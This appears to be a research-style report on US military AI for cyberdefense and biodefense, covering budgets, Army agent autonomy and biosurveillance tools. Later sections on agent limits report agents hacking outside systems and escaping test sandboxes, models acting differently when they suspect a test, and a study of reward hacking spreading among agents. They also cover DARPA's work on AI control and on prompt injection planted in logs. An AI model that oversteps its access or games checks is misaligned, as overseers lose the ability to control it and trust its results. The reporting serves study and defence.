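Cyber Command's AI effort began when Congress told the command and the CIO to write a five-year roadmap for using AI in cyber operations. The instruction was in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, the annual law that sets military policy. Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget* lists the AI office among their partners, and DARPA and the NSA also took part. In 2024 Cyber Command set up an AI task force inside the Cyber National Mission Force to act on the roadmap.

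The task force runs 90-day pilots in which a small team tries a tool in live operations, then keeps it or drops it, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Inside Cybercom’s AI Playbook*. The pilots cover software vulnerabilities, network security, predicting attacks, identifying the attackers and monitoring infrastructure. Gabrielle Hempel, who works for the security company Exabeam, told the outlet that the quick pace suits a fast-changing field, but that the command must also test the tools by attacking them.

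Her point matters most for intrusion detection tools. If a network suffers one serious intrusion a year on average, a 90-day pilot has only about a one-in-five chance of including a serious intrusion. A detector could therefore pass its trial without encountering a real attack, a problem that staged attacks would solve.

The first dedicated money came in the fiscal 2026 request, in which Cyber Command asked for $5 million to start a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations. That was about 0.4% of its $1.3 billion research and development request, and the command moved the money from its operations and maintenance budget, MeriTalk reported. Part of the $5 million was for common data standards. These are probably necessary, because if two units record the same kind of logon in different formats, a model trained on one unit's records may misread the other's.

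US Cyber Command requested $138 million for AI in fiscal 2027, nearly 28 times the earlier amount, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny had become its chief of AI, a new post, in November 2025. The effort therefore has most of the features of a dedicated programme: a mandate from Congress, a budget line and its own staff. Oversight is harder to judge because outsiders can see little of the pilots' results.

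The command expects spending to fall after that, to $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. This would make sense if most of the early money went to one-off work, such as setting up computers, and units later paid for the tools from their ordinary budgets. But models need replacing often and access to them costs money every year, so the later figures may be too low.

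### What the $138 million would buy

The request covers both defence and offence. Breaking Defense lists four areas, only one of which is purely defensive:

- **Defensive operations.** AI would analyse malicious software faster during hunt forward operations, pull useful facts out of intelligence automatically and help to standardise reports.
- **Offensive operations.** AI would help to find targets, plan attacks and work out which enemy activities depend on a given computer system.
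- **Intelligence and reconnaissance.** AI would sort large datasets and track what adversaries are doing, for both attackers and defenders.
- **Shared foundations.** The money would pay for training models, checking that they are reliable, running them in the cloud and teaching staff to use them. It would also pay for systems in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and for AI agents.

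The published descriptions do not divide the $138 million among these areas, so it is unclear how much would go to defenders. The division may not mean much anyway, because a model that analyses captured malware for a defender can also help an attacker write malware, and both uses would share the same computers.

In fiscal 2027, the money would also pay for replicating the AI task force throughout Cyber Command and for language models at several classification levels. People and secure computers probably account for much of the cost. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that running the models can be cheap.

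The $138 million is small compared with other AI spending, and is about 3% of the $4.1 billion that the administration wants for Cyber Command. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. If Congress approves that request, cyber defenders might benefit more from a share of that infrastructure than from their own budget line.

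### What Congress has granted

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 defence budget by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill on 16 November, while the government was running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap funding law, due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

A continuing resolution generally holds spending near the previous year's level and prevents agencies from starting new programmes. If Congress gave the AI line the full $5 million in fiscal 2026, the line would receive about $1 million at that rate for the ten weeks to 11 December, compared with about $27 million under the new request. Cyber Command may be able to move some money into the line from elsewhere, but it would struggle to copy its task force across the command with stopgap funding.

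The delay could last much longer if Congress passes a stopgap for the whole year. That risk has risen, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), because Congress must agree on a very large increase in defence spending just before Democrats take control of both chambers. A full-year stopgap has happened once before, in fiscal 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

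The authorisation acts set policy rather than provide money. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy for protecting its AI systems and security standards for the companies that supply them. Securing AI systems first is sensible, because an intruder who compromised an AI defender would gain access to everything it monitors.

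Congress had still not finished the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 in November. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle it together with the spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The committee's version includes a pilot in which contractors would carry out cyber access operations for Cyber Command, according to *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026). An access operation gets into a target's computers, so the pilot would add to the command's offensive capacity and do little directly to protect its own networks.

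### Commercial models on top-secret networks

The most capable AI models come from companies, but the most sensitive military networks have no connection to the internet. After Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force to work on getting such models onto those networks. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both organisations, announced it in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico.

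On an ordinary network, users send questions to a model running on the AI company's computers, but on a top-secret network the model has to run on machines inside the secure system. Specialists must check that nobody has tampered with it and that it will not reveal one user's secrets to another who lacks the clearance. They must repeat much of this work when a new version comes out.

Time is therefore a large part of the task force's problem. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continues and approval takes six months, defenders on a classified network will be using a model that can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the newest one can. Attackers with access to the newest model will not face that delay. But a rushed approval could put an unsafe system on the networks where a leak would do the most harm,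 so the best answer is probably to make the checks faster, for example by automating the tests each new version must pass.

The Pentagon CIO's rules add to the demand for approved models. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers may not enter non-public Pentagon code or configuration files into an AI service unless it is approved and runs on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An engineer therefore cannot paste a radar's software into a public chatbot to check it for flaws.

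The same guidance treats AI-written code as unverified. A person must review and approve any change that affects security or safety, and the development team remains responsible for the result. Human review makes sense because, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed, a patch can pass automated checks and still be wrong. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. If one model turns out to make a particular mistake, engineers could then find the other code it wrote.

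### AI Forge

AI Forge is a research programme to make AI reliable enough for national security. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body that tests AI models. University teams do the research in short projects and get access to the computing power and models of leading AI companies. According to *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for research teams, eight of those companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the research problems at a workshop in January 2026.

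The programme's three subjects all matter to a defender that wants to rely on an AI agent, though the programme is not specific to cyberdefense. One is interpretability, which means working out why a system acted as it did. Suppose an agent spends a night investigating alerts and then wrongly cuts off a supply depot. The mistake may have begun hours earlier, when the agent misread a record. DARPA wants tools that can trace a failure back through a long series of steps, even when investigators cannot see inside the model.

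Another subject is AI control, which means making a system do what its operators intend and stopping it when it does not. DARPA is looking for secure enclosures that prevent an agent from carrying secret data onto a less secret network, a problem the joint task force also faces. Because checking every action beforehand would be too slow, DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and monitoring the others afterwards. The third subject is adversarial robustness, or how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it, such as instructions to the AI hidden in a network log.

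DARPA also wants better tests, because capable agents can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Commanders would learn little from one of Cyber Command's 90-day pilots if the agent behaved well only when it recognised the trial. AI Forge has not funded research for long enough to be judged by its results. Its value to cyberdefense will depend on whether Cyber Command or one of the services pays to turn a university prototype into a tool that works on military networks.

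### The missing strategy

The Pentagon's last overall cyber strategy dates from 2023. Its 24-page public summary modestly updated the 2018 version, according to The Record's *Pentagon’s new cyber strategy takes lessons from offensive ops*. Sutton's office has been writing a replacement, which officials first promised for summer 2026. In September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that the release was imminent, but no public version appears to have come out by early December.

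Sutton told Congress that the strategy's purposes include defending military networks, gaining a strategic advantage and giving the president more options. Her three priorities are to build cyber operations into every kind of warfare, gain an advantage over adversaries and reorganise the cyber forces. An action plan will come with the strategy. Defense One found a job advertisement in which the contractor Parsons put the plan at about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort, without describing them.

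This outline suggests that defence will have to compete for attention. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Sutton told a conference in September that her "one single priority" was a stronger set of capabilities for the president and the defence secretary, and that demand for them far exceeds supply. Her examples were mostly operations against enemies. She also warned about attackers who corrupt the data that AI learns from, and said that the Pentagon should not repeat with AI the mistake of building the internet first and securing it later. The DoD Cyber Defense Command is, however, developing a joint task force to defend critical infrastructure, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon is shaping its next cyber strategy*.

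The budget is harder to assess because there is no published strategy. Congress is considering $138 million for AI without a public statement of how the Pentagon will balance better protection for its own networks with more attacks on other people's.

### Overlap, pilots and people

About 500 organisations had a role in the Pentagon's cyberspace operations in 2025, according to a report that September from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found potential overlap among the training courses that the military branches run separately and among the organisations that provide cybersecurity services. It recommended that the Pentagon consider merging some of these courses and organisations.

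AI could easily add to the overlap, because each of these organisations can now buy or build its own detector. Some duplication is useful, since two different detectors are unlikely to miss all the same intruders. But small offices rarely have the staff to measure a tool's false-alarm rate properly, and the Pentagon gains nothing from testing the same product many times. Sharing test results would save most of that effort while letting the services choose different tools.

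The US military has had mixed success in turning AI pilots into lasting programmes. The AI task force has done best, growing from an experiment in one part of Cyber Command into the model for a command-wide programme, although that programme depends on money Congress has yet to grant. Panoptic Junction reached a pilot with Cyber Command, but it is unclear whether the tool has permanent funding. The systems from the AI Cyber Challenge moved permanently to a civilian foundation. The Army has begun further experiments with AI agents, including Project Griffin and Task Force Lexington, which has planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

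Staffing is the most serious weakness. In *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, Vincent (2026) reports that Mark Gorak of the CIO's office said in November that the Pentagon was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. In written testimony to the Senate, Sutton acknowledged that the military has trouble recruiting suitable people, keeping experienced staff whom companies can pay more, and training staff for specialised work. According to slides published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the military often treated its cyber specialists as generalists and moved them to unrelated jobs. Such moves are particularly damaging to AI cyberdefense programmes, because an AI specialist who has just learned how a network behaves is hard to replace.

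Leadership has been unstable too. Cyber Command went nearly a year without a Senate-confirmed leader, and Rudd came from special operations with no direct cyber experience, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short*. In November 2026 President Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the CIO who had issued the rules on AI-written code, to lead the White House's cyber office, according to JNS's *Pentagon’s Kirsten Davies to lead White House cyber office*. She had been Pentagon CIO for less than a year.

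The Pentagon is trying to fix the staffing problem through an overhaul called Cyber Command 2.0, which aims to let people specialise and stay in their field. In summer 2026 the Pentagon approved extra pay for the most skilled uniformed operators, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Looks to Scale, Reward Its Top Cyber Talent*. Representative Pat Fallon has questioned whether the budget request supports the overhaul properly, MeriTalk reported. AI training will become compulsory for all 79 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity roles, and Gorak said that recruiters will test candidates on practical tasks instead of judging them by their degrees or years of experience.

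Before her move, Davies argued that the Pentagon has to use technology to get more from the skilled people it has (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). If the 240,000 figure includes the 24,000 empty posts, AI would have to save the other 216,000 people about 11% of their time to make up for the shortfall. Savings on that scale are plausible for routine work such as sorting alerts or writing reports. They would help less if the shortage is mainly of experts who can judge whether an AI-written patch is safe, because wider use of AI gives those experts more to review.

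## How much may AI agents do on military networks without a person?

Military organisations can make up for a shortage of cyber staff partly by letting AI agents do more of the work. A detector can only raise an alert, but an agent can also disable an account, block a connection or cut a computer off from the network. The US Army is now working out which of these actions an agent may take without a person's approval on its part of the military network.

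### Five steps from alert to action

Suppose an agent notices that a computer in a brigade headquarters is sending data to an unfamiliar server abroad. The agent could do anything from notifying an analyst to blocking the traffic immediately.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Points out the suspicious computer | Investigates and responds | Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring tool |
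| Recommends | Suggests blocking the server | Chooses a response and carries it out | GHOSTCREW, which suggests moves to Army red teams |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the block and waits | Approves or rejects it | An agent that drafts a firewall rule for an analyst to sign off |
| Acts and reports | Blocks the server and tells an analyst | Checks the block afterwards and can reverse it | The automatic responses that the Army wants from Project Griffin |
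| Acts alone | Blocks the server | Sets the rules but does not review each case | An email filter that discards known malicious attachments |

Most of the Army's current tools belong near the top of the table. NimbusAI searches the Army's network data and identifies threats, and a soldier decides how to intercept them, according to EIN Presswire's *Speed as a Weapon*.

The first three steps keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an action before the system takes it. At the fourth step the person is only "on the loop", watching and able to step in. The steps apply to individual actions rather than whole systems, so one agent might discard a malicious attachment on its own but still need approval to disable a general's account.

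### What approval costs and what it prevents

If a request for approval waits 40 minutes in a night-shift queue, an intruder who starts exploiting the network within 30 minutes, as QBE estimates, will already be doing so before the analyst sees the request. Approval also protects the network only if the analyst has time to consider each request. An analyst who receives 500 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each and will probably start approving them out of habit.

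A wrong automatic action can do as much harm as an attack. Hull (2026) writes in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* that commanders cannot manoeuvre or supply their forces at speed if they lose the networks that move troops, control airfields or support medical care. An agent that mistakenly isolated one of those networks in combat could leave a unit without orders, ammunition deliveries or medical evacuation.

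A simple calculation shows how certain an agent should be before it acts without approval. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *D* the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits for approval, and *C* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Assuming the person would have made the right decision, acting at once is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*).

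Suppose waiting for a person allows 10 units of damage if an alert is real. Blocking an outside server for ten minutes does 1 unit of harm if the alert is false, so the agent should act when it is more than 9% sure the alert is real. Cutting off a headquarters in battle because of a false alert might do 100 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 91%. In the hypothetical network described earlier, less than 1% of the raw alerts were real, too few to justify either action. Of the alerts that passed a second check, 46% were real, enough to justify the ten-minute block but not cutting off the headquarters.

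These figures are invented, and a real commander would have trouble estimating *C* and *D*. Still, the formula shows that better staffing can partly substitute for autonomy. If an analyst always answers within two minutes, *D* might fall from 10 to 1, and the agent would need to be 50% sure before blocking the server by itself.

### How Task Force Lexington trains its agents

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents and work out how far to trust them. Its roughly ten members took about 45 days to produce agents that could follow human workflows, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost.

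Each agent has a work role taken from the human cyber force, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion). It also has a job qualification record, as a soldier does, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says agents train to the same standard as people.

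An agent first practises in a sandbox, a closed test environment where its mistakes cannot harm the live network. The task force then gradually lets it onto the Army's live network, while people check its work. They retrain it if it makes a mistake, and if it does well, they loosen its limits a little and move on to the next task. By August the command had 17 groups of agents searching military networks every day, as well as agents working as red teams.

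By October the task force had mapped out a Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, including network analysts and analytic support. Human Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders on important networks and help secure those networks. Eubank said his staff had built the roles and were training the agents in the sandbox, DefenseScoop reported, but he did not describe a complete team defending a live network.

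It is unclear how closely people supervise the agents already on military networks. According to MeriTalk, Eubank said in October that all work has a human in the loop, but also that the machine teams check in with their human teams daily. With only a daily check, people could not approve each action before the agents take it. The two statements could both be true if the agents only search and report between checks, which would put them on the first two steps.

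Loosening limits by stages is sensible, but an agent needs a much longer record than a new soldier does. If an agent takes 300 actions without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its serious error rate is below about 1%. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day could still make ten serious mistakes daily at that rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 actions without a serious mistake. A long record matters even more when an agent is copied, because every copy has the same blind spots, whereas a soldier's blind spots affect only that soldier's work. Retraining can also change how an agent behaves on tasks it used to do well, so its earlier record no longer fully applies.

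Eubank said none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but they have done only a few months of narrow work under tight limits.

### Project Griffin and the power to respond

Panoptic Junction already looks for threats on the Army's network, and Project Griffin would let agents respond to them. The project came out of an April 2026 exercise at the Pentagon, where executives from 14 technology companies worked through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an enemy's AI launched attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Eubank left with 19 points to improve, none of them a specific product, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*.

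The Army asked companies for proposals in August. It accepted them for only a week and received 108, from which it selected ten companies and then two, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. Harper (2026) reports in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the pilot is worth $2.6 million in total. That is probably enough for a prototype but far too little to protect the whole Army network. Task Force Secure, another part of Army Cyber Command, will operate the system.

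The system will read data from the Army's network sensors and send commands to existing security tools, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. The Army listed seven kinds of response, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must be able to set the minimum confidence required for each level of response. The Army also requires a full record of every action, an "undo" function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending high-level actions within seconds.

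These are good requirements, but they cannot prevent all the harm. The kill switch only stops actions that have not happened yet, and only if somebody realises it is needed. Undoing a block restores the connection, but messages that a unit needed during the block still arrive late.

The Army has not decided which responses an agent may take without a person. AFCEA reported that Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said agents would respond together with a human operator and "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He said this raises unresolved policy and legal questions. In October he described automatic responses within limits that an operator sets. Eubank thinks the main question will be whether people are ready to let an agent act. Hiring the companies before answering that question is reasonable for a pilot, provided the software can work at any of the five steps.

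### Mistakes, and attackers who provoke them

An agent could mistakenly lock out a logistics officer who is moving a brigade overseas at short notice. Detection tools learn what is normal mostly from peacetime activity. In a war, people work at odd hours, from new places, on borrowed computers, so harmless activity looks more suspicious just when a mistake does the most harm. An agent that performs well in garrison for a year may therefore need tighter limits, or at least new tests, when its unit deploys.

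An attacker can also trick an agent into disconnecting a healthy computer. If the agent isolates any computer that shows signs of infection, an intruder who can fake those signs on a headquarters computer can get it disconnected without breaking into the headquarters itself. Instructions that an attacker plants for the AI to read are also more dangerous when the agent can change the network than when it only writes summaries.

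Agents are also targets, because one that can patch servers or disable accounts needs passwords that give it broad access. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies that vulnerable agents on the network would leave it more exposed than before. The military can cap how many computers an agent can isolate in an hour, or require evidence from two separate sensors so that an attacker has to fool both. Both safeguards also slow the response to a real attack.

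### Agents that exceed their task

An agent may also exceed its limits while pursuing the right goal. For example, an agent told to remove an intruder might find an administrator's password and use it to enter a system that nobody authorised it to touch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta confirmed in 2026 that agents had behaved unexpectedly during internal tests and hacked into outside systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*. Sok called one such incident a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. On a military network, an enemy would try to cause similar incidents.

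Newer models are better at staying within their limits. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1%.

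The scenarios that produced the 3.1% figure were designed to tempt Mythos 5.2 to overstep, so its rate in ordinary work could be much lower. Anthropic found overstepping by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. At that rate, a team of agents producing 100,000 outputs a day could still overstep up to ten times daily.

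A bigger reason for caution is that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Any programme that promotes agents partly on their behaviour in a sandbox, as Task Force Lexington does, faces the same difficulty.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

A team of agents has an additional weakness because its members learn from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which a correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway,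 for example by writing in the answer the test expected.

In most of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. In networks of 256 agents that began with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

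About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. The task was also artificial because an honest agent could not pass. But network defence has similar pressures. Suppose a team closes a repair job whenever the vulnerability scanner stops reporting the flaw. One agent might switch off the relevant check instead of fixing the flaw, and the other agents would then see in the shared log that this was a quick way to close the job.

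Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating if it came before the system accepted the cheat, but had little effect afterwards. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance also reduced cheating. An Army team would therefore check repairs with a second scanner, which the agents cannot see or change, before the result enters the shared log.

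Some agents report misconduct by other agents. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical conjectures, and within an hour some of them had found a way to cheat and shared it. Others audited the false proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, The Indian Express reported. The agents used the same message channels to spread the cheat and to oppose it. Cutting off communication between agents would remove some of the warnings, so it seems better to keep the channels open and have people monitor them.

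### What to automate first

The Army answers these risks by arguing that adversaries will use agents whatever the United States does. Pugh said in October that the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears". He is right that refusing to use agents would not slow attackers, but his argument does not show which actions an agent should take alone.

In the earlier formula, faster attackers increase *D*, the damage done while an agent waits. If *D* doubles from 10 to 20, the certainty needed to block an outside server falls from 9% to 5%. For cutting off a headquarters in battle, it falls only from 91% to 83%. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for automating actions that do little harm when mistaken, but barely change it for the most dangerous ones. Attackers can also be more reckless, because a mistake by an attacker's agent may crash someone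 else's computer or set off an alarm, while a mistake by a defender's agent disrupts its own side.

A practical way to start is to order the actions by how easily they can be undone. DefenseScoop names only two of the seven responses on the Army's list, temporary firewall blocks and patching. The other actions in this table are examples, and the starting steps are suggestions.

| Action | How to reverse it | Harm if the alert is false | Step to start at |
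|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra records of suspicious activity | Nothing to reverse | Uses some storage | Acts alone |
| Block an outside server for ten minutes | The block expires | Usually a short interruption | Acts and reports |
| Make a user log in again | The user logs in | A minute's delay, or more in the field | Acts and reports |
| Isolate one office computer | Reconnect it | One person cannot work | Acts and reports |
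| Disable an administrator's account | Restore the account | May lock out the person who could fix the problem | Acts after approval |
| Patch a server | Reinstall the old version | May break other software | Acts after approval |
| Cut off a headquarters or weapon system | Reconnect it, though the lost time is gone | A unit may lose its orders in combat | Recommends |

Patching comes late in this order because a faulty patch can pass its tests and go unnoticed for weeks.

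The right step also depends on where and when the agent acts. Blocking a server for even ten minutes is dangerous if it carries targeting data to an artillery battery under fire. Commanders therefore need a list of systems that agents may not touch without a person's approval, and must update it as forces move from base into combat.

For actions an agent takes by itself, an automatic time limit is probably a better safeguard than an undo button. Somebody has to notice a mistake before undoing it, and a unit that has just lost its network may have no way to report the problem. A ten-minute block on network traffic ends even if nobody notices it. If the threat is real, the agent can renew the block while an analyst investigates.

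## What can AI do to protect forces against biological threats?

In biodefense, AI mostly produces information, such as a warning, the name of a pathogen, a forecast or the design of a drug, whereas in cyberdefense an AI agent can block a server by itself. People still have to isolate the sick, run trials and manufacture doses, so AI saves more time early in an outbreak than later. The evidence that AI helps is also weaker in biodefense than in cyberdefense, because much of it comes from the offices and companies that build the tools.

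### Noticing an outbreak

A biosurveillance system learns how many people normally report sick at each clinic, then flags unusual increases. Clinic records come late, since people see a doctor only after they fall ill. The US Army therefore wants AI to combine them with environmental, logistics, chemical, biological and intelligence data, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*. A few extra coughs at one base might mean nothing on their own, but they would be more worrying if the base pharmacy had also run short of fever medicine and a wastewater sample had contained an unfamiliar virus. Lieutenant Colonel David Kingery, the Army's senior biodefense adviser, told Vincent that the analysis will always have a human in the loop.

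If cases in a barracks double every three days, a commander who learns of the outbreak nine days (three doublings) earlier faces an eighth as many cases, for example 10 instead of 80. If symptoms take six days to appear, there are about four infected people for every visible case, so the commander has to deal with 40 infected people instead of 320. The commander might then need to close only one barracks instead of the whole base.

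Gaining those nine days is hard. Suppose the base clinic normally sees about 40 people a day with fever and a cough. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 6, so the system might raise an alarm at 53. The outbreak begins with one extra patient a day and doubles every three days. On day 12 it brings 16 extra patients, enough to set off the alarm, but nine days earlier it brought only two. No algorithm can reliably detect two extra patients in a count that varies this much. Even without an outbreak, the alarm would go off about ten times a year at one base and nearly three times a day across 100 such bases.

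New kinds of data can reveal an outbreak much earlier than better analysis of existing clinic data can. For example, finding the same unfamiliar virus in two patients' samples is a strong warning, no matter how many other people have coughs that day.

### The Biosurveillance Information Platform

The Pentagon is developing the Biosurveillance Information Platform to bring such data together. It appears to have grown out of an earlier call for a cloud-based tool that would take in data, answer analysts' questions, anticipate threats and keep every level of command informed. The Pentagon preferred companies with experience writing Top Secret software, according to ExecutiveGov's *Defense Department Issues CSO for AI-Powered Biosurveillance Data Analysis Platform*.

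Five companies won work on a prototype in March 2025. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that Bana Solutions was to take in and display the data, and Booz Allen Hamilton was to fit the technology into the Pentagon's existing systems. Cyberhill Partners, data.world and KUNGFU.AI were to supply secure software, AI analysis and knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as which ship called at which port and who supplied its food. If sailors on two ships fall ill, an analyst can search the graph for what the ships had in common.

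Cyberhill Partners was still developing the AI functions in June 2026, using a commercial platform from the software firm ServiceNow, according to its *Cyberhill Develops AI-Enabled Biosurveillance Mission Applications for the Department of War* (2026). The plan in 2025 was to evaluate the prototype against simulated threats. A good test would be to insert invented outbreaks into real clinic records from past years, then count how many days of warning the platform gains and how many false alarms it raises.

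A warning also has to reach somebody who can use it. Military analysts already write reports that help regional commands set health rules for their troops. The analysts also exchange data with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Center for Medical Intelligence, according to the Military Health System's *Integrated Biosurveillance*. If the new platform uses Top Secret intelligence, its builders will need a way to warn clinic doctors who lack the clearance to see it.

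### Identifying the pathogen

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen, so a doctor has to suspect the right one before ordering it. Untargeted sequencing avoids this problem by reading all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares the sequenced fragments with a database of known organisms. Most fragments come from the patient or from harmless bacteria, and the software has to find the few that come from a pathogen.

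New Army sequencing kits are no bigger than a computer printer and analyse samples on a laptop without a cloud connection. They can classify a sample as a known or new threat in about a day, compared with weeks when it has to be sent back to the United States, according to Defense One's *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (2026). Amina Zeidan, an Army microbiologist, said that junior soldiers without doctorates can follow protocols she wrote to run the technology unsupervised.

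This seems to be the use of AI in biodefense closest to everyday military work. It also saves time when delay is most harmful. If cases double every three days and nobody acts until the result arrives, waiting two more weeks lets them grow about 25-fold.

Field samples are harder to analyse than a clean swab from a doctor's office because they contain dust, fibres and animal tissue. Suppose one genetic fragment in 10 million comes from the pathogen and a sequencing kit reads 5 million fragments. There is about a 61% chance that it reads none from the pathogen, so a negative result would be only weak evidence that the pathogen is absent. Finding a pathogen in air or dust is hard enough that the Department of Homeland Security opened a competition in September 2026 with up to $999,990 in prizes for algorithms that can do it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Augurs Major Biosurveillance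 Investments*.

The Pentagon's Joint Science and Technology Office, which develops chemical and biological defences, is working on sequencing and faster tests. Its SPADES software uses machine learning and a database of distinctive genetic signatures to identify unknown organisms in a sample, as Bunja (2026) describes in *The Shield and The Spear*. The office also wants automated equipment that can turn a sample into a new test for the pathogen it contains "in a matter of hours, not weeks", and the test would run on devices that units already have. A medical unit could then sequence samples from the first few patients and use the simpler test on everyone else.

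The office is trying out Dragon Medic, its field system for making tests, at major military exercises. Making a test in hours instead of weeks would be a big improvement, but Bunja's account, which relies on the office's own officials, gives no accuracy figures, and checking a test takes longer than designing it. If a new test wrongly flagged 2% of healthy people, then in a camp of 5,000 recruits with 10 real infections, it would send about 100 healthy recruits into isolation. Developers need samples from many healthy people to measure that error rate. They also need samples from patients to measure how many infections the test misses, and patients are scarce at the start of an outbreak.

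### Forecasting the spread

A commander who knows what the disease is still has to decide how strict to be. Epidemic models help by estimating how many people will fall ill under different measures. The simplest, the SIR model, divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered:

- new infections per day = *β* × *I* × *S* / *N*
- recoveries per day = *γ* × *I*

Here *S* is the number of susceptible people, *I* the number infected and *N* the total. *β* is the number of people each infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and *γ* is the share of infected people who recover each day. At the start of an outbreak, each case infects *β* / *γ* others on average, and cases grow at a daily rate of *β* − *γ*.

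Cases in the barracks double every three days, which means a growth rate of about 0.23 per day. If people stay infectious for five days, *γ* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.43, so each case infects about 2.2 others. The commander has to prevent more than 54% of those infections to make the outbreak shrink. If a new study shows that people stay infectious for ten days, the same growth rate means that each case infects 3.3 others, and the commander has to prevent 70%. Measures that prevent 60% would no longer be enough.

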